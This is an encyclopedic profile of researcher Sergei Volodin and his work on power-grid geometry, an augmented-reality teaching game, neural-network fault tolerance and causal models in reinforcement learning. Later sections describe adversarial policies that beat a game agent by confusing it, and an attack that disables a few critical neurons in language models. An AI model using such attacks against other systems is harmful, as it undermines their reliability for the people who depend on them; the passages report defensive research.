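# Sergei Volodin: engineering, AI safety research and the founding of Tournesol

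## Who is Sergei Volodin, and how did they come to AI safety?

Sergei Volodin is a software engineer and machine learning researcher. They received a master's degree in computer science in 2021 from EPFL, the Swiss federal technical university in Lausanne, and interned at Google and at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre in Berkeley, California. They also list themselves as a co-founder of Tournesol, a platform where people compare YouTube videos to improve recommendations. Much of their later research relates to AI safety, which aims to prevent AI systems from causing unintended harm. Before that, they worked on trading systems, software for escape rooms, the mathematics of power grids, and a game that taught teenagers to add vectors.

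Public information about Volodin is scarce. Most of the dates are self-reported, from a CV on the website of EPFL Alumni, the university's graduate network. Papers, a thesis and published code confirm some of its entries.

### Career

Volodin gives these positions and dates in the CV:

| Dates | Position | Organisation |
|---|---|---|
| June 2015 to July 2018 | Founder and lead backend developer | EscapeControl |
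| July 2015 to February 2016 | Software engineer | A trading start-up, not named |
| September 2016 to July 2017 | Research intern | Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology (Skoltech) |
| September 2017 to October 2019 | Research assistant | EPFL |
| November 2019 to February 2020 | Software engineering intern | Google |
| June to September 2020 | Summer intern | CHAI |
| June 2020 to May 2021 | Co-founder, lead backend and machine learning developer | Tournesol |
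| 2021 | Master's degree in computer science | EPFL |
| September 2021 to May 2022 | Software engineer | Fave |
| From May 2023 | Machine learning graduate engineer | Sony Semicon (EU) |

EscapeControl made hardware and software for escape rooms. A central server controlled the devices in the room, and customers could program it in a visual code editor on a web page. By Volodin's count, about 40 rooms in Russia and other countries used the system before its three engineers sold the project to a client. Volodin wrote the server software and also handled sales and technical support. During the first months, Volodin had a second job at a high-frequency trading start-up, where profit depended on how fast the program reacted. They worked on reducing the delay and on connecting the firm to an exchange in London. Volodin lists similar server work at Tournesol, including the backend, the database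 and system administration, with the same monitoring tools.

Searches in English and Russian found no record of where Volodin studied before EPFL. Their CV lists only the master's degree. *CauseOccam*, their master's thesis (Volodin, 2021), thanks the mathematician Boris Polyak for a discussion of their bachelor's thesis in 2017 but does not name the university.

After the master's degree, Volodin became the first full-time engineer at Fave. They built its backend, looked for ways to obtain data from outside services with privacy guarantees, and analysed the company's database to improve its ranking of results. The EPFL Alumni entry for Sony lists May 2023 as both the start and end month, so it does not show when that job ended. No later job was found, nor any record outside the CV of the work at EscapeControl, the trading firm, Fave or Sony.

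The newest public item with Volodin's name on it is an April 2025 paper on the vector game, *Going Down the Abstraction Stream with Augmented Reality and Tangible Robots*, by Volodin, Dillenbourg and colleagues. The paper gives an EPFL address for Volodin, but the CV dates Volodin's work on the game to 2017 and 2018. The address probably reflects where the research took place and is weak evidence of where Volodin worked in 2025.

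### Power grids at Skoltech

The Skoltech internship concerned a geometry problem that arises in electricity supply. Engineers describe the state of a grid by the voltages at its nodes, or buses. Dymarsky and Turitsyn (2018) explain in *Convexity of Solvability Set of Power Distribution Networks* that the power flowing in or out at each bus is a quadratic function of those voltages. Each choice of voltages therefore produces a list of powers. The solvability set contains every list that some choice of voltages can produce, and the grid cannot meet a demand for power outside this set.

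In mathematical terms the grid defines a quadratic map. It takes a vector x of n numbers (the voltages) to m numbers (the powers), and each output has the form

f_k(x) = xᵀA_k x + 2b_kᵀx, for k = 1, …, m,

where the matrix A_k and the vector b_k depend on the network. The solvability set is the image of this map, written F. The question is whether F is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points of F stays inside F.

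Convexity makes optimization much easier. When the image is convex, the problem of running the grid optimally has a zero duality gap, according to *Quadratic transformations* (2016), a conference talk abstract. This means an easier companion problem has the same optimal value. Only some grids have this property.

In *Geometry of quadratic maps via convex relaxation*, Dymarsky, Gryazina and colleagues (2018) approached the problem through the convex hull of F, the smallest convex set that contains it. Volodin, the third of four authors, is listed as affiliated with both Skoltech and EPFL, which confirms the internship. A computer can efficiently test whether a point lies in the hull. A power demand outside the hull is also outside F, so the grid cannot meet it. But a demand inside the hull may still fall into a dent of F, so the test cannot show that the grid can meet it. It is therefore useful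 to know whether F has dents and where they begin.

Checking this is NP-hard once there are more than two outputs, which means that computer scientists expect no method to be fast in every case. Dymarsky and colleagues used a random search instead:

1. Start from a point inside the hull and choose a random direction.
2. Move in that direction to the boundary of the hull, and compute the plane that touches the hull there.
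3. Check where this plane touches F. Where F bulges outward, the plane touches it at a single point. Where F has a dent, the plane bridges the dent and typically meets F along a parabola, which is not a convex set.

One such parabola proves that F is not convex. A dent covers a small but finite range of directions, so each random try has some chance of hitting it. If many tries all fail, then for a typical map, F is almost certainly convex.

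Even when F has dents, part of it may be usable. The algorithm cuts F with a plane and looks for the largest convex piece below the cut. If z(c) is the height at which the dent with touching direction c begins, the highest safe cut is the minimum of z(c) over all the dents. With few outputs there may be only a handful of dents to compare, but with more outputs they form a continuous family, which has too many members to list. The algorithm then searches the family by gradient descent, repeatedly taking a small step that lowers z(c) and projecting the result back onto the family.

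In the EPFL Alumni CV, Volodin claims this part of the work, writing that they extended an existing algorithm to cover the infinite case. The paper treats that case at length but does not specify who did what, so it confirms that Volodin took part but not how much they contributed.

The published tests are small. In an artificial example with three inputs and three outputs, the dents begin at heights of 1/3, 0.3656 and 74/75, and the program correctly returned 1/3. For one three-bus grid the program matched the exact answer, and for another it returned 1.4506, where a hand calculation gave 1.4512. The tests don't include the large distribution networks that Volodin lists in the CV as an application of the problem.

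The code, a MATLAB library named CAQM, is on Volodin's GitHub account. Polyak co-wrote the paper, and in the master's thesis Volodin credits him with introducing them to primal-dual methods, a family of techniques for optimizing under constraints. Volodin used these methods again in the thesis, applying them to neural networks.

### A pirate ship that teaches vectors

At EPFL, Volodin first worked with the CHILI Lab, which builds robots and software for education. Volodin and colleagues built a game to teach students to add vectors, which are quantities with a size and a direction, such as velocity. Even university students make mistakes when adding vectors graphically, such as picking the opposite direction or the wrong magnitude. The team suspected that the usual teaching is too abstract, so they based the game on concreteness fading, in which learners begin with physical objects and move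 by stages to symbols.

Pupils played in pairs, each with a tablet, a printed map of a river and a Cellulo, a small robot that can drive itself or be moved by hand. The robot represented a pirate ship, and the pair had to steer it to a treasure on the other bank. They set its velocity on a separate sheet marked like a protractor and then placed it at the dock. The robot drove in the direction given by the sum of its own velocity, the wind and the current. Each pair had eight minutes and could try as often as they liked.

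The tablet showed the scene in augmented reality, with computer graphics laid over the camera picture. The first levels showed leaves blowing in the wind and waves moving with the current, without arrows. The next levels added arrows for the wind and the current. Then the animations disappeared, and the pupils had to move arrows on a virtual canvas to predict the ship's course. The last stage was a test with vectors alone.

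For the graphics to stay in place, the tablet must calculate its position relative to the paper. Volodin states in their CV that they wrote the software for this, and the claim is supported by the documentation for CHILI Lab's *AR module for QML*, which lists Volodin first among four contacts. The library recognises patterns of random dots, which are less distracting than the usual high-contrast markers. It processes about 30 camera frames a second, and on Android it uses the device's motion sensors to correct the picture between frames.

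The team tried the game with high-school pupils, aged about 16 on average, whose mathematics teacher said they had no previous knowledge of vectors. Volodin and colleagues report 30 participants in the abstract but fourteen pairs in the description of the experiment. They found a positive learning gain between tests taken before and after the game, which is encouraging but limited evidence for the method. All the pairs went through the same stages, so there was no comparison group taught with an ordinary lesson. The second test also included mirror images of the first test's ten questions, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

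### The turn to AI safety

No first-person account of why Volodin took up AI safety has turned up. Their profile on GreaterWrong, a site that mirrors discussion forums popular with AI safety researchers, contains comments but no biography. The remaining evidence is indirect and comes from the order of their projects, the people they thank, and the reasons they give for the work.

The order of the projects suggests that Volodin turned towards AI safety in 2018 and 2019, when Volodin moved from educational technology to work with El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi on the fault tolerance of neural networks. A neural network is a program made of simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron combines numbers from the previous layer and passes on a result, and training adjusts the strength of the connections until the output is useful. A network is fault tolerant if its output stays nearly unchanged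 when some of its parts fail. Researchers can study this purely as an engineering problem, so the work is at most an early sign of an interest in safety.

Volodin's later projects are closer to AI safety. At Google, at CHAI and in the master's thesis, they worked on reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Such an agent may do well on its task even though nobody can explain its choices. Volodin gives this as a reason for the thesis, arguing that safety guarantees require people to understand the agent and that neural networks are hard to understand because they have so many parameters. The dangers Volodin mentions include self-driving cars crashing and recommender systems (software that chooses what content to show users) presenting polarizing or misleading material.

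The second danger is also the subject of Tournesol, which Volodin had been building until two months before they submitted the thesis. A platform that relies on its users' judgments also has to deal with users who may try to manipulate the result. Byzantine resilience is a system's ability to keep working when a minority of its participants behave arbitrarily or maliciously. A plain average lacks this resilience because a single absurd score can move it a long way, whereas the median hardly changes. In the EPFL Alumni CV, Volodin describes Tournesol's algorithms as "byzantine-proof", and in the summary they call themselves an EPFL graduate "interested in AI safety research".

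In the thesis acknowledgments, Volodin thanks El-Mhamdi and Lê Nguyên Hoang, among others, for discussions of causality and machine learning in 2019 and 2020. Hoang worked on AI security at EPFL and is co-founder and president of Tournesol, according to *Lê Nguyên Hoang*, a short biography from Polytechnique Insights. Volodin also thanks Hoang for conversations about AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal reinforcement learning agent, and thanks El-Mhamdi for introducing them to a hypothesis about consciousness and simple models of the world.

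These two may have drawn Volodin into AI safety, but an existing interest could just as well have led Volodin to seek them out. Volodin worked with both, and the dates would fit the first explanation, though none of the thanks mentions safety.

By the time Volodin finished the thesis, they were taking part in debates about AI safety. On the Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on AI safety, they commented on a post called *Force neural nets to use models then detect these*, which proposed making neural networks use internal models that people can find. Volodin welcomed the idea and wanted a common language for AI safety and mainstream deep learning. They thought the ethical problems of existing AI could be seen as smaller versions of the problems that artificial general intelligence would bring.

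Volodin also objected that an agent with a better model of its environment is easier to understand but can also plan and generalize better, so the same research might make AI more capable and bring general intelligence sooner. They asked the post's author how to weigh that risk against the gain in safety. Volodin wrote that their own attempt at understandable models, their master's thesis, worked "only for small grid-worlds and toy benchmarks so far".

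## What did Volodin and El-Mhamdi find about neural networks that lose neurons?

Before the thesis, Volodin studied what happens when parts of a neural network stop working, which they and their co-authors presented as an AI safety problem. They worked with El-Mhamdi at EPFL's Distributed Computing Laboratory, which Rachid Guerraoui leads. Volodin and El-Mhamdi found that a wide network can tolerate random losses if its computation is spread across many neurons, and that a short calculation can then estimate the damage. Ordinary training does not reliably produce such networks, and forcing it to do so reduced accuracy in their tests.

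The work has two main versions. In *Fatal Brain Damage*, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Volodin (2019) derived a first set of estimates. Andrei Kucharavy then joined them for a version with stronger guarantees, *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2020). Its supplement dates from September 2019.

The safety argument concerns neuromorphic hardware, chips whose physical circuits act as the neurons and connections. These chips could cut the energy use of machine learning by several orders of magnitude, but their parts are unreliable. A single neuron can fail while the rest keep running, whereas on an ordinary computer, where the network is software, a failure usually stops the whole machine. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a fault in a critical application could cause a wrong decision and lead to financial losses or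 deaths, and they call fault tolerance an overlooked safety issue.

### Measuring the damage

In their model, each neuron fails independently with probability p, and a failed neuron outputs zero. If y is the output of the intact network and ŷ is the output after the failures, the error is Δ = ŷ − y. The network's loss measures how wrong its answers are. A network is (ε, δ)-fault tolerant if the probability that failures raise its loss by ε or more is at most δ.

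Checking this directly means trying every combination of failed neurons, but a layer of 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ combinations. Even calculating the average error is NP-hard, like the convexity problem Volodin had studied at Skoltech.

The proof uses the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of the integers in a list add up to zero. El-Mhamdi and colleagues feed the integers into a small network that outputs 1 when its inputs sum to zero. A failed input removes one integer from the sum, so random failures can produce any subset, and the average error shows whether any subset sums to zero. As written, the proof overlooks the case where every input fails, which also makes the sum zero. This is easy to fix by comparing the average with the probability of that case instead of with zero.

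In earlier work at the laboratory, *When Neurons Fail* (El Mhamdi and Guerraoui, 2017) gave tight worst-case bounds on how many neurons can fail without harming the result. But worst-case bounds typically multiply together the most that each layer could amplify an error. If every layer could double it, the bound after ten layers would be 1,024 times the original error. Real inputs rarely trigger the worst case in every layer, so these bounds are usually far too pessimistic.

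### The theorem

The 2019 theorem estimates the average error and its spread. It assumes that failures are rare (p at most about 0.001), that layers are wide (at least about 100 neurons), and that the network approaches a continuous limit, in which nearby neurons in a layer compute similar things. Widening such a layer is like adding pixels to a photograph of the same scene, because the new neurons fill the gaps between the old ones.

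Let a_i be the output of neuron i in the failing layer, and let s_i = a_i · ∂y/∂a_i. Losing neuron i changes the network's output by roughly −s_i. Theorem 1 states that

mean of Δ ≈ −p Σ s_i

variance of Δ ≈ p Σ s_i²

The neglected terms are of order (p + 1/n)² for the mean and (p + 1/n)³ for the variance, where n is the number of neurons in the layer. Calculating the sums takes about as long as running the network once. In the continuous limit each s_i is about c/n for some constant c, so the variance is about p · n · (c/n)² = pc²/n. The variance falls as the layer gets wider, but the mean does not.

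El-Mhamdi and colleagues illustrate this with two extreme cases. One network averages n interchangeable neurons that all output 1, and the other relies on a single neuron and ignores the rest. If each neuron fails with probability p = 0.001 and n = 100, both networks lose 0.001 of their output on average, but the variance is p(1 − p)/n, or about 0.00001, for the averaging network and p(1 − p), or about 0.001, for the other. One failure lowers the averaging network's output from 1 to 0.99, while the other network loses its whole output one time in a thousand. At least five neurons must fail for the averaging network to lose 0.05 of its output, which happens about 7 times in 100 million.

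Extra neurons therefore help only if the network uses them. In a network with standard random weights, the variance stays proportional to p however wide the layer is, because neighbouring neurons have nothing in common. Training helps separately, because by the end of it small changes in the weights barely affect the loss. Losing a neuron is equivalent to setting its outgoing weights to zero, so to first order, random failures leave the average loss on the training data unchanged.

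The same formula can guide network design. The variances from different layers add up, so one narrow layer can become a single point of failure. For a fixed total number of neurons, the best width for each layer is proportional to the square root of its failure probability times a constant that measures its sensitivity.

### Building a tolerant network

El-Mhamdi and colleagues added penalties to the training loss, a technique called regularization, to produce networks that meet the assumptions. One penalty, the sum of s_i² calculated for the loss, discourages reliance on any one neuron. Another grows when neighbouring neurons have very different weights. Two more keep the weights balanced and limit their size.

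The full algorithm works as follows:

1. Train the network with the penalties. If its weights are too unbalanced or not smooth enough, increase the relevant penalty and train again.
2. Calculate the mean and variance of the error from Theorem 1. If the mean exceeds ε, stop, because more neurons will not reduce it.
3. Use Chebyshev's inequality to bound the probability of a large error by the variance divided by (ε − mean)². If this bound is above 1/3, add neurons, increase the penalty on s_i² and train again.
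4. Once the bound is below 1/3, build R copies of the network in hardware and use the median of their outputs.

The copies are needed because Chebyshev's inequality gives a loose bound. In the averaging example, it only guarantees that the chance of losing 0.05 of the output is below about 0.4%, although the true chance is tens of thousands of times smaller. The median of the copies' outputs stays accurate as long as most of the copies do.

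The calculation for this last step contains an error. El-Mhamdi and colleagues say that the median fails with a probability below (1/3)^(R/2), which is about 0.002% for 20 copies. That is the chance that ten particular copies all fail, but any ten of the 20 could fail. If each copy fails independently a third of the time, at least half of them fail in about 9% of cases. The risk still falls exponentially as copies are added, so the method works in principle. But at the same failure rate per copy, reducing the risk to 0.001% would take roughly 150 copies, and faults that affect several copies at once would weaken the guarantee further.

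### What the experiments found

Most of the tests used small networks and MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In one, El-Mhamdi and colleagues trained networks of about 100 neurons with different amounts of dropout, a method that randomly switches neurons off during training. They then let neurons in the first layer fail with probability 0.05 and checked whether their formulas could identify the networks trained with more dropout. The variance formula put 3.6% of pairs of networks in the wrong order, compared with 50% for random guessing. The mean formula got 40.8% wrong, and a worst-case bound got between 25% and 32% wrong.

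They also compared three image-recognition networks on one image, with p = 0.01 at every layer:

| Network | Layers | Parameters per layer, on average | Variance of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 23 | about 6 million | about 0.000000008 |
| VGG19 | 26 | about 5.4 million | about 0.00000001 |
| MobileNet | 93 | about 44,000 | about 0.0001 |

The results fit the prediction that wider networks tolerate faults better. But the comparison cannot isolate the effect of width, because MobileNet also has about four times as many layers where neurons can fail, and a single image is little evidence. In a separate test on VGG16, the formula correctly predicted the size of the error.

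The continuous limit was harder to obtain. In ordinary MNIST networks, the influence of each neuron fell too slowly with width for the theorem to apply. The smoothness penalty corrected this, and the variance then fell as 1/n, but accuracy dropped from 98% to 90%, a fivefold increase in mistakes. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that smooth networks can in theory represent any function, so the loss of accuracy may be avoidable. On a small dataset of Boston house prices, the networks were smooth enough without the penalty.

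A test of the full algorithm on MNIST aimed for ε = 0.009 and δ = 0.00001 and ended with 500 neurons in the first layer and 20 copies. The first network it trained already met the target in practice but was not smooth enough for the proof, and making it smoother at first increased the failures. The algorithm provides a guarantee, but the test does not show that it makes a network safer than ordinary training does. The penalty on s_i² gave about the same resilience as dropout, which is simpler.

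### Where the guarantee stops

Theorem 1 uses a Taylor expansion, which predicts the effect of a change from the slope at the starting point. This requires smooth functions, but many networks, including VGG and MobileNet, use ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and has a kink at zero. If a neuron's input is just below zero, the slope there is zero, so the formula predicts that the neuron will keep outputting zero, even though a failure in an earlier layer could push its input above zero. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that few neurons are close enough to the kink for this to matter. Their code includes a tool for replacing functions like ReLU with smooth ones.

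The stated guarantee also covers only layers where p² ≤ 1/n ≤ p. At p = 0.001, a layer must have between 1,000 and a million neurons, so many layers that meet the basic width assumption are too narrow for it. The limit doesn't apply to the averaging example because it is linear, so its Taylor expansion is exact.

An attacker who chooses which neurons to disable can do far more damage than random failures. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched 21 language models for neurons that the models could not do without. In one model with 70 billion parameters, disabling two such neurons still left "Paris" as the most likely answer to a question about the capital of France. Disabling a third cut the probability of "Paris" from 46% to 0.0005%. If each neuron failed at random with probability 0.001, all three would fail together only once in a billion cases. The theorem's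 first-order formula can miss this kind of damage because it adds up the effects of single failures, and some damage appears only when several neurons fail together.

### What later research found about random faults

Newer hardware studies support the basic case for redundancy. In *A Controlled Diagnostic Study of Hardware-Induced Distortions in Hardware-Aware Training* (2026), the error from faulty weights shrinks with the square root of the number of copies averaged, which matches the 2019 example. In *XBTorch* (2026), averaging redundant copies raised accuracy from below 40% to above 80% in a simulation where 20% of a chip's devices were stuck. That fault rate is far higher than the 2019 assumption of rare failures allows. A chip design in *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) comes closer to that assumption. It pairs devices so that one can compensate for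 the other, which would reduce a 1% device fault rate to a 0.01% weight fault rate.

The assumption of independent failures is weaker. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) uses it only as a first approximation, because real faults can hit many neighbouring cells at once. Faulty circuits can also output values other than zero. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), simulated faults in a graphics processor, the usual chip for AI, also produced infinities and altered numbers, often with several wrong bits. Such errors already affect conventional hardware. *TrainSDC* (2026) cites an estimate by the team behind Google's Gemini models that undetected hardware errors could disturb training every one to two weeks.

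The largest test of random faults so far is by McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026), in *Fault-tolerant foundation models*. They trained thousands of language models, with up to about a billion parameters, while randomly setting blocks of four weights to zero. This imitates a chip that detects its own arithmetic errors and discards the affected results, so outputting zero can be a realistic failure. They compared each model with the smaller fault-free model that performed equally well. As the models grew, the useful share of their capacity fell and then, beyond a certain size, rose.

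Models trained without faults were fragile, and extra training data could make them perform worse when faults appeared during use. This agrees with the 2019 conclusion that size alone does not protect a network. McCourt and colleagues used a different solution, however. They exposed the models to faults during training, as dropout does, and did not need to make neighbouring neurons alike. The added resilience required more training data, and it is still only conjectured to continue in much larger models.

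### Volodin's share of the work

In the EPFL Alumni CV, Volodin lists a theoretical bound, tests in the programming library TensorFlow and a presentation at the DS3 summer school. The papers confirm that Volodin took part. They list authors alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who did most, but *Fatal Brain Damage* names Volodin as the contact for correspondence, which suggests a substantial role. The laboratory's code repository, *Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit*, contains the TensorFlow experiments, but its description doesn't identify who wrote them.

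It is also unclear whether the later version passed peer review. In it, El-Mhamdi and colleagues thank reviewers from two leading machine learning conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, for criticism of earlier drafts. An online index lists the paper under a third conference, ICLR 2020, but no record of an acceptance has turned up.

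## What did Volodin study at Google, at CHAI and in the master's thesis?

Volodin's three reinforcement learning projects all dealt with the problem that an agent can do well in training while relying on the wrong clues. At Google, Volodin rewarded an agent for finding mistakes in its own model of a game, and in the master's thesis they tried to learn such models directly from pixels. Both methods worked in small games. At CHAI, they looked for a defence against opponents that win by confusing an agent. They found new ways to confuse it, but no reliable defence.

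### Roosters and sunrises

A spurious correlation is a pattern between two things, neither of which causes the other. Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020), in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, give the example of a rooster that crows before every sunrise. Someone who has always lived near roosters might use the crowing to predict the sunrise. Moving away would expose the mistake, because the sun would still rise without the crowing. Moving away is an intervention, an action that tests a model by changing some variables. The paper lists Volodin's affiliation as Google Research, which confirms the internship in the CV.

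The model is a causal graph, a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. A linear formula predicts the next value of each variable from the current values of all of them. A penalty pushes most of the weights towards zero, and the graph gets an arrow wherever a weight stays large. This method, known as Granger causality, only checks whether one variable helps to predict another, so some arrows may not reflect real causes.

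Which arrows appear depends on the data, and the data depend on the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions. Let L_π(G) be the squared prediction error of graph G on data collected by policy π. Volodin and colleagues define the correct graph as

G* = arg min_G max_π L_π(G)

For each graph, this means finding the policy that makes its predictions look worst, and then choosing the graph with the smallest worst-case error.

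Their mathematical version of the rooster example has two clues. One works everywhere but fails with probability p, like a noisy measurement of the sun's position. The other is perfect near roosters and useless elsewhere. Relying on the noisy clue gives an error of at most p, while relying on the rooster can give an error of 1, so the definition favours the noisy clue.

An agent that acts at random may never learn this. If a share q of its episodes ends away from the roosters, the best-fitting model gives the noisy clue a weight of q/(p + q − pq). With p = 0.1 and q = 0.001, the weight is 0.01, so the model relies almost entirely on the rooster. If half the episodes end away from the roosters, the weight rises to 0.91.

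Volodin and colleagues prove that if some graph predicts everything perfectly, random actions are enough in theory without interventions, because they eventually produce all the relevant data. Interventions help when the clues are noisy and informative situations are hard to reach.

### Rewarding an agent for proving itself wrong

The method begins with random actions and fits a graph to the results. It then trains the agent on a new reward designed to expose errors in the graph, adds the new data to the old, and fits the graph again. Volodin and colleagues compared three such rewards:

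| Method | What earns the reward |
|---|---|
| Loss | Reaching situations that the graph predicts badly |
| Edge | Making a supposed cause high while its supposed effect stays low |
| Node | Setting one variable to a chosen value while otherwise behaving much as before |

They tested the rewards in a small grid world. The agent loses health at every step and must eat food to survive. It can also collect keys to open chests, which earn points in the game, and press a button that only turns a lamp on or off.

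In environment B, the map forces the agent to pick up a key before it reaches the food. The agent therefore usually has a key when its health rises, and a model can wrongly learn that keys improve health. The food signal is noisy, which makes this mistake more likely. To expose the error, the agent has to open a chest, which uses up the key, and then eat.

Random actions and training on the game's ordinary reward almost never led to the correct graph. Volodin and colleagues ran each setting ten times in environment B, with 0, 5 or 20 interventions, and Loss did best. Edge and Node worked quickly once they targeted the right arrow or variable, but finding it became harder as the game grew. On a larger map with random layouts, the correct graph appeared only with interventions.

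Each setting was run only ten times, so the ranking of the three methods is less certain than the benefit of intervening at all. The researchers wrote the code that turned the agent's observations into variables, and they added combinations such as "food is here and the agent has a key" so that linear formulas would be enough. The method could therefore select among explanations that people had supplied, but it could not create new variables.

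### Learning the variables from pixels

The thesis removed that help. As an example, Volodin uses CartPole, a game about balancing a pole on a moving cart. Each picture contains 720,000 numbers, but four are enough to describe the motion: the position and speed of the cart and of the pole. CauseOccam, the system in the thesis, tries to find such variables by training three parts together:

- A decoder turns the picture into a few numbers, called features.
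- A model predicts the next features from the current ones and the agent's action. Each possible arrow has a switch, and training tries to leave as few switches on as possible.
- A reconstructor rebuilds the picture, or predicts the reward, from the features.

Without the reconstructor, the decoder could output the same numbers every time, which would be easy to predict but useless. Volodin compares this to closing one's eyes and correctly predicting darkness.

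Training normally works by small adjustments, but a switch can only be on or off, so CauseOccam adjusts the probability that each switch is on. It compares the prediction error with the switch on and off, and raises the probability if the error is lower with the switch on.

The system also balances accuracy against simplicity, using the primal-dual approach that Polyak had shown Volodin. The weight on accuracy grows while the predictions are too poor and shrinks once they are good enough. The model first learns to predict with many arrows and then loses the unnecessary ones.

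A graph with few arrows can still be hard to understand. Volodin proves that a sufficiently complicated decoder could pack the entire state of any deterministic game into one number, leaving only three arrows. In a grid of four cells, for example, the decoder could number the cells from 1 to 4. This takes one feature instead of two coordinates, but predicting the effect of each move requires a lookup table. With two coordinates, each move changes one of them by one. Volodin argues that networks of limited size cannot number the cells of large grids this way, so the method depends on choosing a suitable network size.

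### What CauseOccam recovered

The simplest test, SparseMatrix, used five numbers that change according to a fixed matrix with seven non-zero entries. CauseOccam found the correct graph in about three minutes when it received the numbers directly. When Volodin mixed the numbers together first, CauseOccam sometimes found a graph with too many arrows.

VectorIncrement, a more demanding game, has five counters, and each action raises one of them. CauseOccam received the counters only as images of digits, with the pixels scrambled in a fixed order. Volodin expected a graph with 24 arrows, but after about seven and a half hours the system found a correct graph with fewer.

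CauseOccam found a shortcut by learning features for time and only four of the five counters. Exactly one counter rises at each step, so the five always add up to the number of steps, and the fifth can be calculated by subtracting the other four from the time. Time alone also predicts when the game ends, whereas Volodin's graph had used all five counters for this. The result is a success, but it also shows that the simplest graph may differ from the one a person would draw, and someone reading it would have to work out how to recover the fifth counter.

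The last test used KeyChest, the grid world from the Google project. CauseOccam recovered the agent's two coordinates and, in a separate six-hour run, its health. The thesis shows no graph for the full game with food, keys and chests, so it leaves open whether CauseOccam could avoid the mistake Volodin had studied at Google, confusing the effect of food with that of keys. He suggests combining the two methods in future work.

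Volodin also reports that training sometimes failed to reach the required accuracy or got stuck in a local minimum, a solution that no small change improves. The best settings varied between games. An extra transformation of the features worsened results in a two-counter version of VectorIncrement, but learning in KeyChest was much slower without it.

### Are real environments that simple?

CauseOccam assumes that each variable depends on only a few others. In *Dynamic Sparsity*, Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in eight simulated robotics tasks. They collected a million steps per task from trained agents and calculated how much a tiny change in each variable would affect every variable at the next step. If one variable's effect on another is always zero, the causal graph needs no arrow from the first to the second.

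Such gaps were rare. Four of the tasks had none, and in the other four, between 5% and 19% of the possible links between state variables were always zero. One of the tasks without gaps was a version of CartPole, in which all 20 possible links were active at some point. Volodin had expected eight. His count also omits the obvious link from the pole's angle to its speed, which exists because gravity makes a tilted pole fall faster.

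This does not refute CauseOccam. Pandaram and colleagues used the simulator's variables, whereas CauseOccam can choose its own, which might give a simpler graph. But they also found that many links switch on and off. For example, a robot finger affects an object only while touching it. A single fixed graph has to include that link all the time, so it cannot show when the link matters. Pandaram and colleagues recommend models whose connections depend on the current state.

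### Opponents that win by falling over

At CHAI, Volodin studied a more hostile version of the same problem. An adversarial policy is trained to beat a particular opponent, often by confusing it with odd behaviour rather than by playing well. Adam Gleave, later the external expert for Volodin's thesis, had demonstrated such policies with colleagues in simulated robot games. Czempin and Gleave (2022) note in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* that the attackers needed only 3% as much training as their victims.

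Volodin chose the game YouShallNotPass, in which a runner tries to cross a line behind a blocker. A normal blocker uses its arms and body to stop the runner, but an adversarial blocker may fall down, and the runner then loses its balance without being touched. In a draft write-up, Volodin explains this as a spurious correlation, in which the runner has learned to base its movements on the blocker's pose, so an unfamiliar pose disrupts them.

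Training the runner against the adversary fixes that weakness, but the runner loses its ability to beat a normal blocker. Training it against both restores its performance, but only until someone trains a new adversary against it.

Volodin's main idea was to repeat this contest in "bursts" of exponentially increasing length. The blocker trains while the runner stays fixed, then they swap. The longer turns give each side more time to learn to counter the other. Volodin also had the runner play half of its games against a normal blocker and the rest against one or more adversaries.

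The code is in the *better-adversarial-defenses* repository on CHAI's GitHub account, HumanCompatibleAI. It matches this description, which confirms the project but not who wrote the code. It connects a software library that plays the games to another that trains the policies, because the first library alone could not reproduce the earlier results.

### What the bursts achieved

The runner's results swung back and forth against a single adversary but stabilized when Volodin added the normal blocker. With five adversaries, the runner usually lost. Volodin suggests this was because it faced six different opponents with a network no larger than each of theirs.

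The adversaries in that experiment developed new behaviours, including doing the splits, jumping while seated and falling on their backs. But these adversaries were weak against runners from the experiment with one adversary. Volodin found no correlation between the length of the bursts and the runner's robustness.

The draft sets three requirements for a good defence. The runner should still do well against a normal blocker, beat every adversary found so far, and lose little against new ones. Volodin does not report a runner that met all three.

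### Why there may be no best player

Volodin also concluded that YouShallNotPass is not transitive, meaning that no single ranking can explain who beats whom. In a transitive game, each policy has a rating, and the difference between two ratings determines the result. Such ratings cannot exist if blocker A beats runner 1, runner 1 beats blocker B, blocker B beats runner 2, and runner 2 beats blocker A, because A's rating would have to be higher than itself.

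The evidence from the bursts is weak. The weakest link in the cycle is a win rate of about 54%, which Volodin reports as a strength of 8% (the distance from 50%, divided by 50%). Neither the draft nor the description of the code gives the number of games. In 100 games between equal opponents, a given side wins at least 54 about a quarter of the time. A 54% win rate would need about 600 games to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and more if Volodin searched many pairs of policies for a cycle.

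The earlier results that Volodin summarizes also support this conclusion, because they form another cycle. The original runner beats the second adversary, which beats the retrained runner, which beats the first adversary, which beats the original runner. The draft includes no win rates for this cycle.

Cycles make defence harder, because beating one opponent may mean losing to another, but defence is still possible. In rock-paper-scissors, which is also a cycle, a player who chooses at random has no advantage over anyone but cannot be exploited.

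### Later attempts at a defence

Czempin and Gleave tested a similar idea in two much simpler games. They trained an agent against a population of opponents and measured how long a new adversary needed to beat it. They compared this with self-play, in which an agent trains against a copy of itself or a single partner that learns alongside it.

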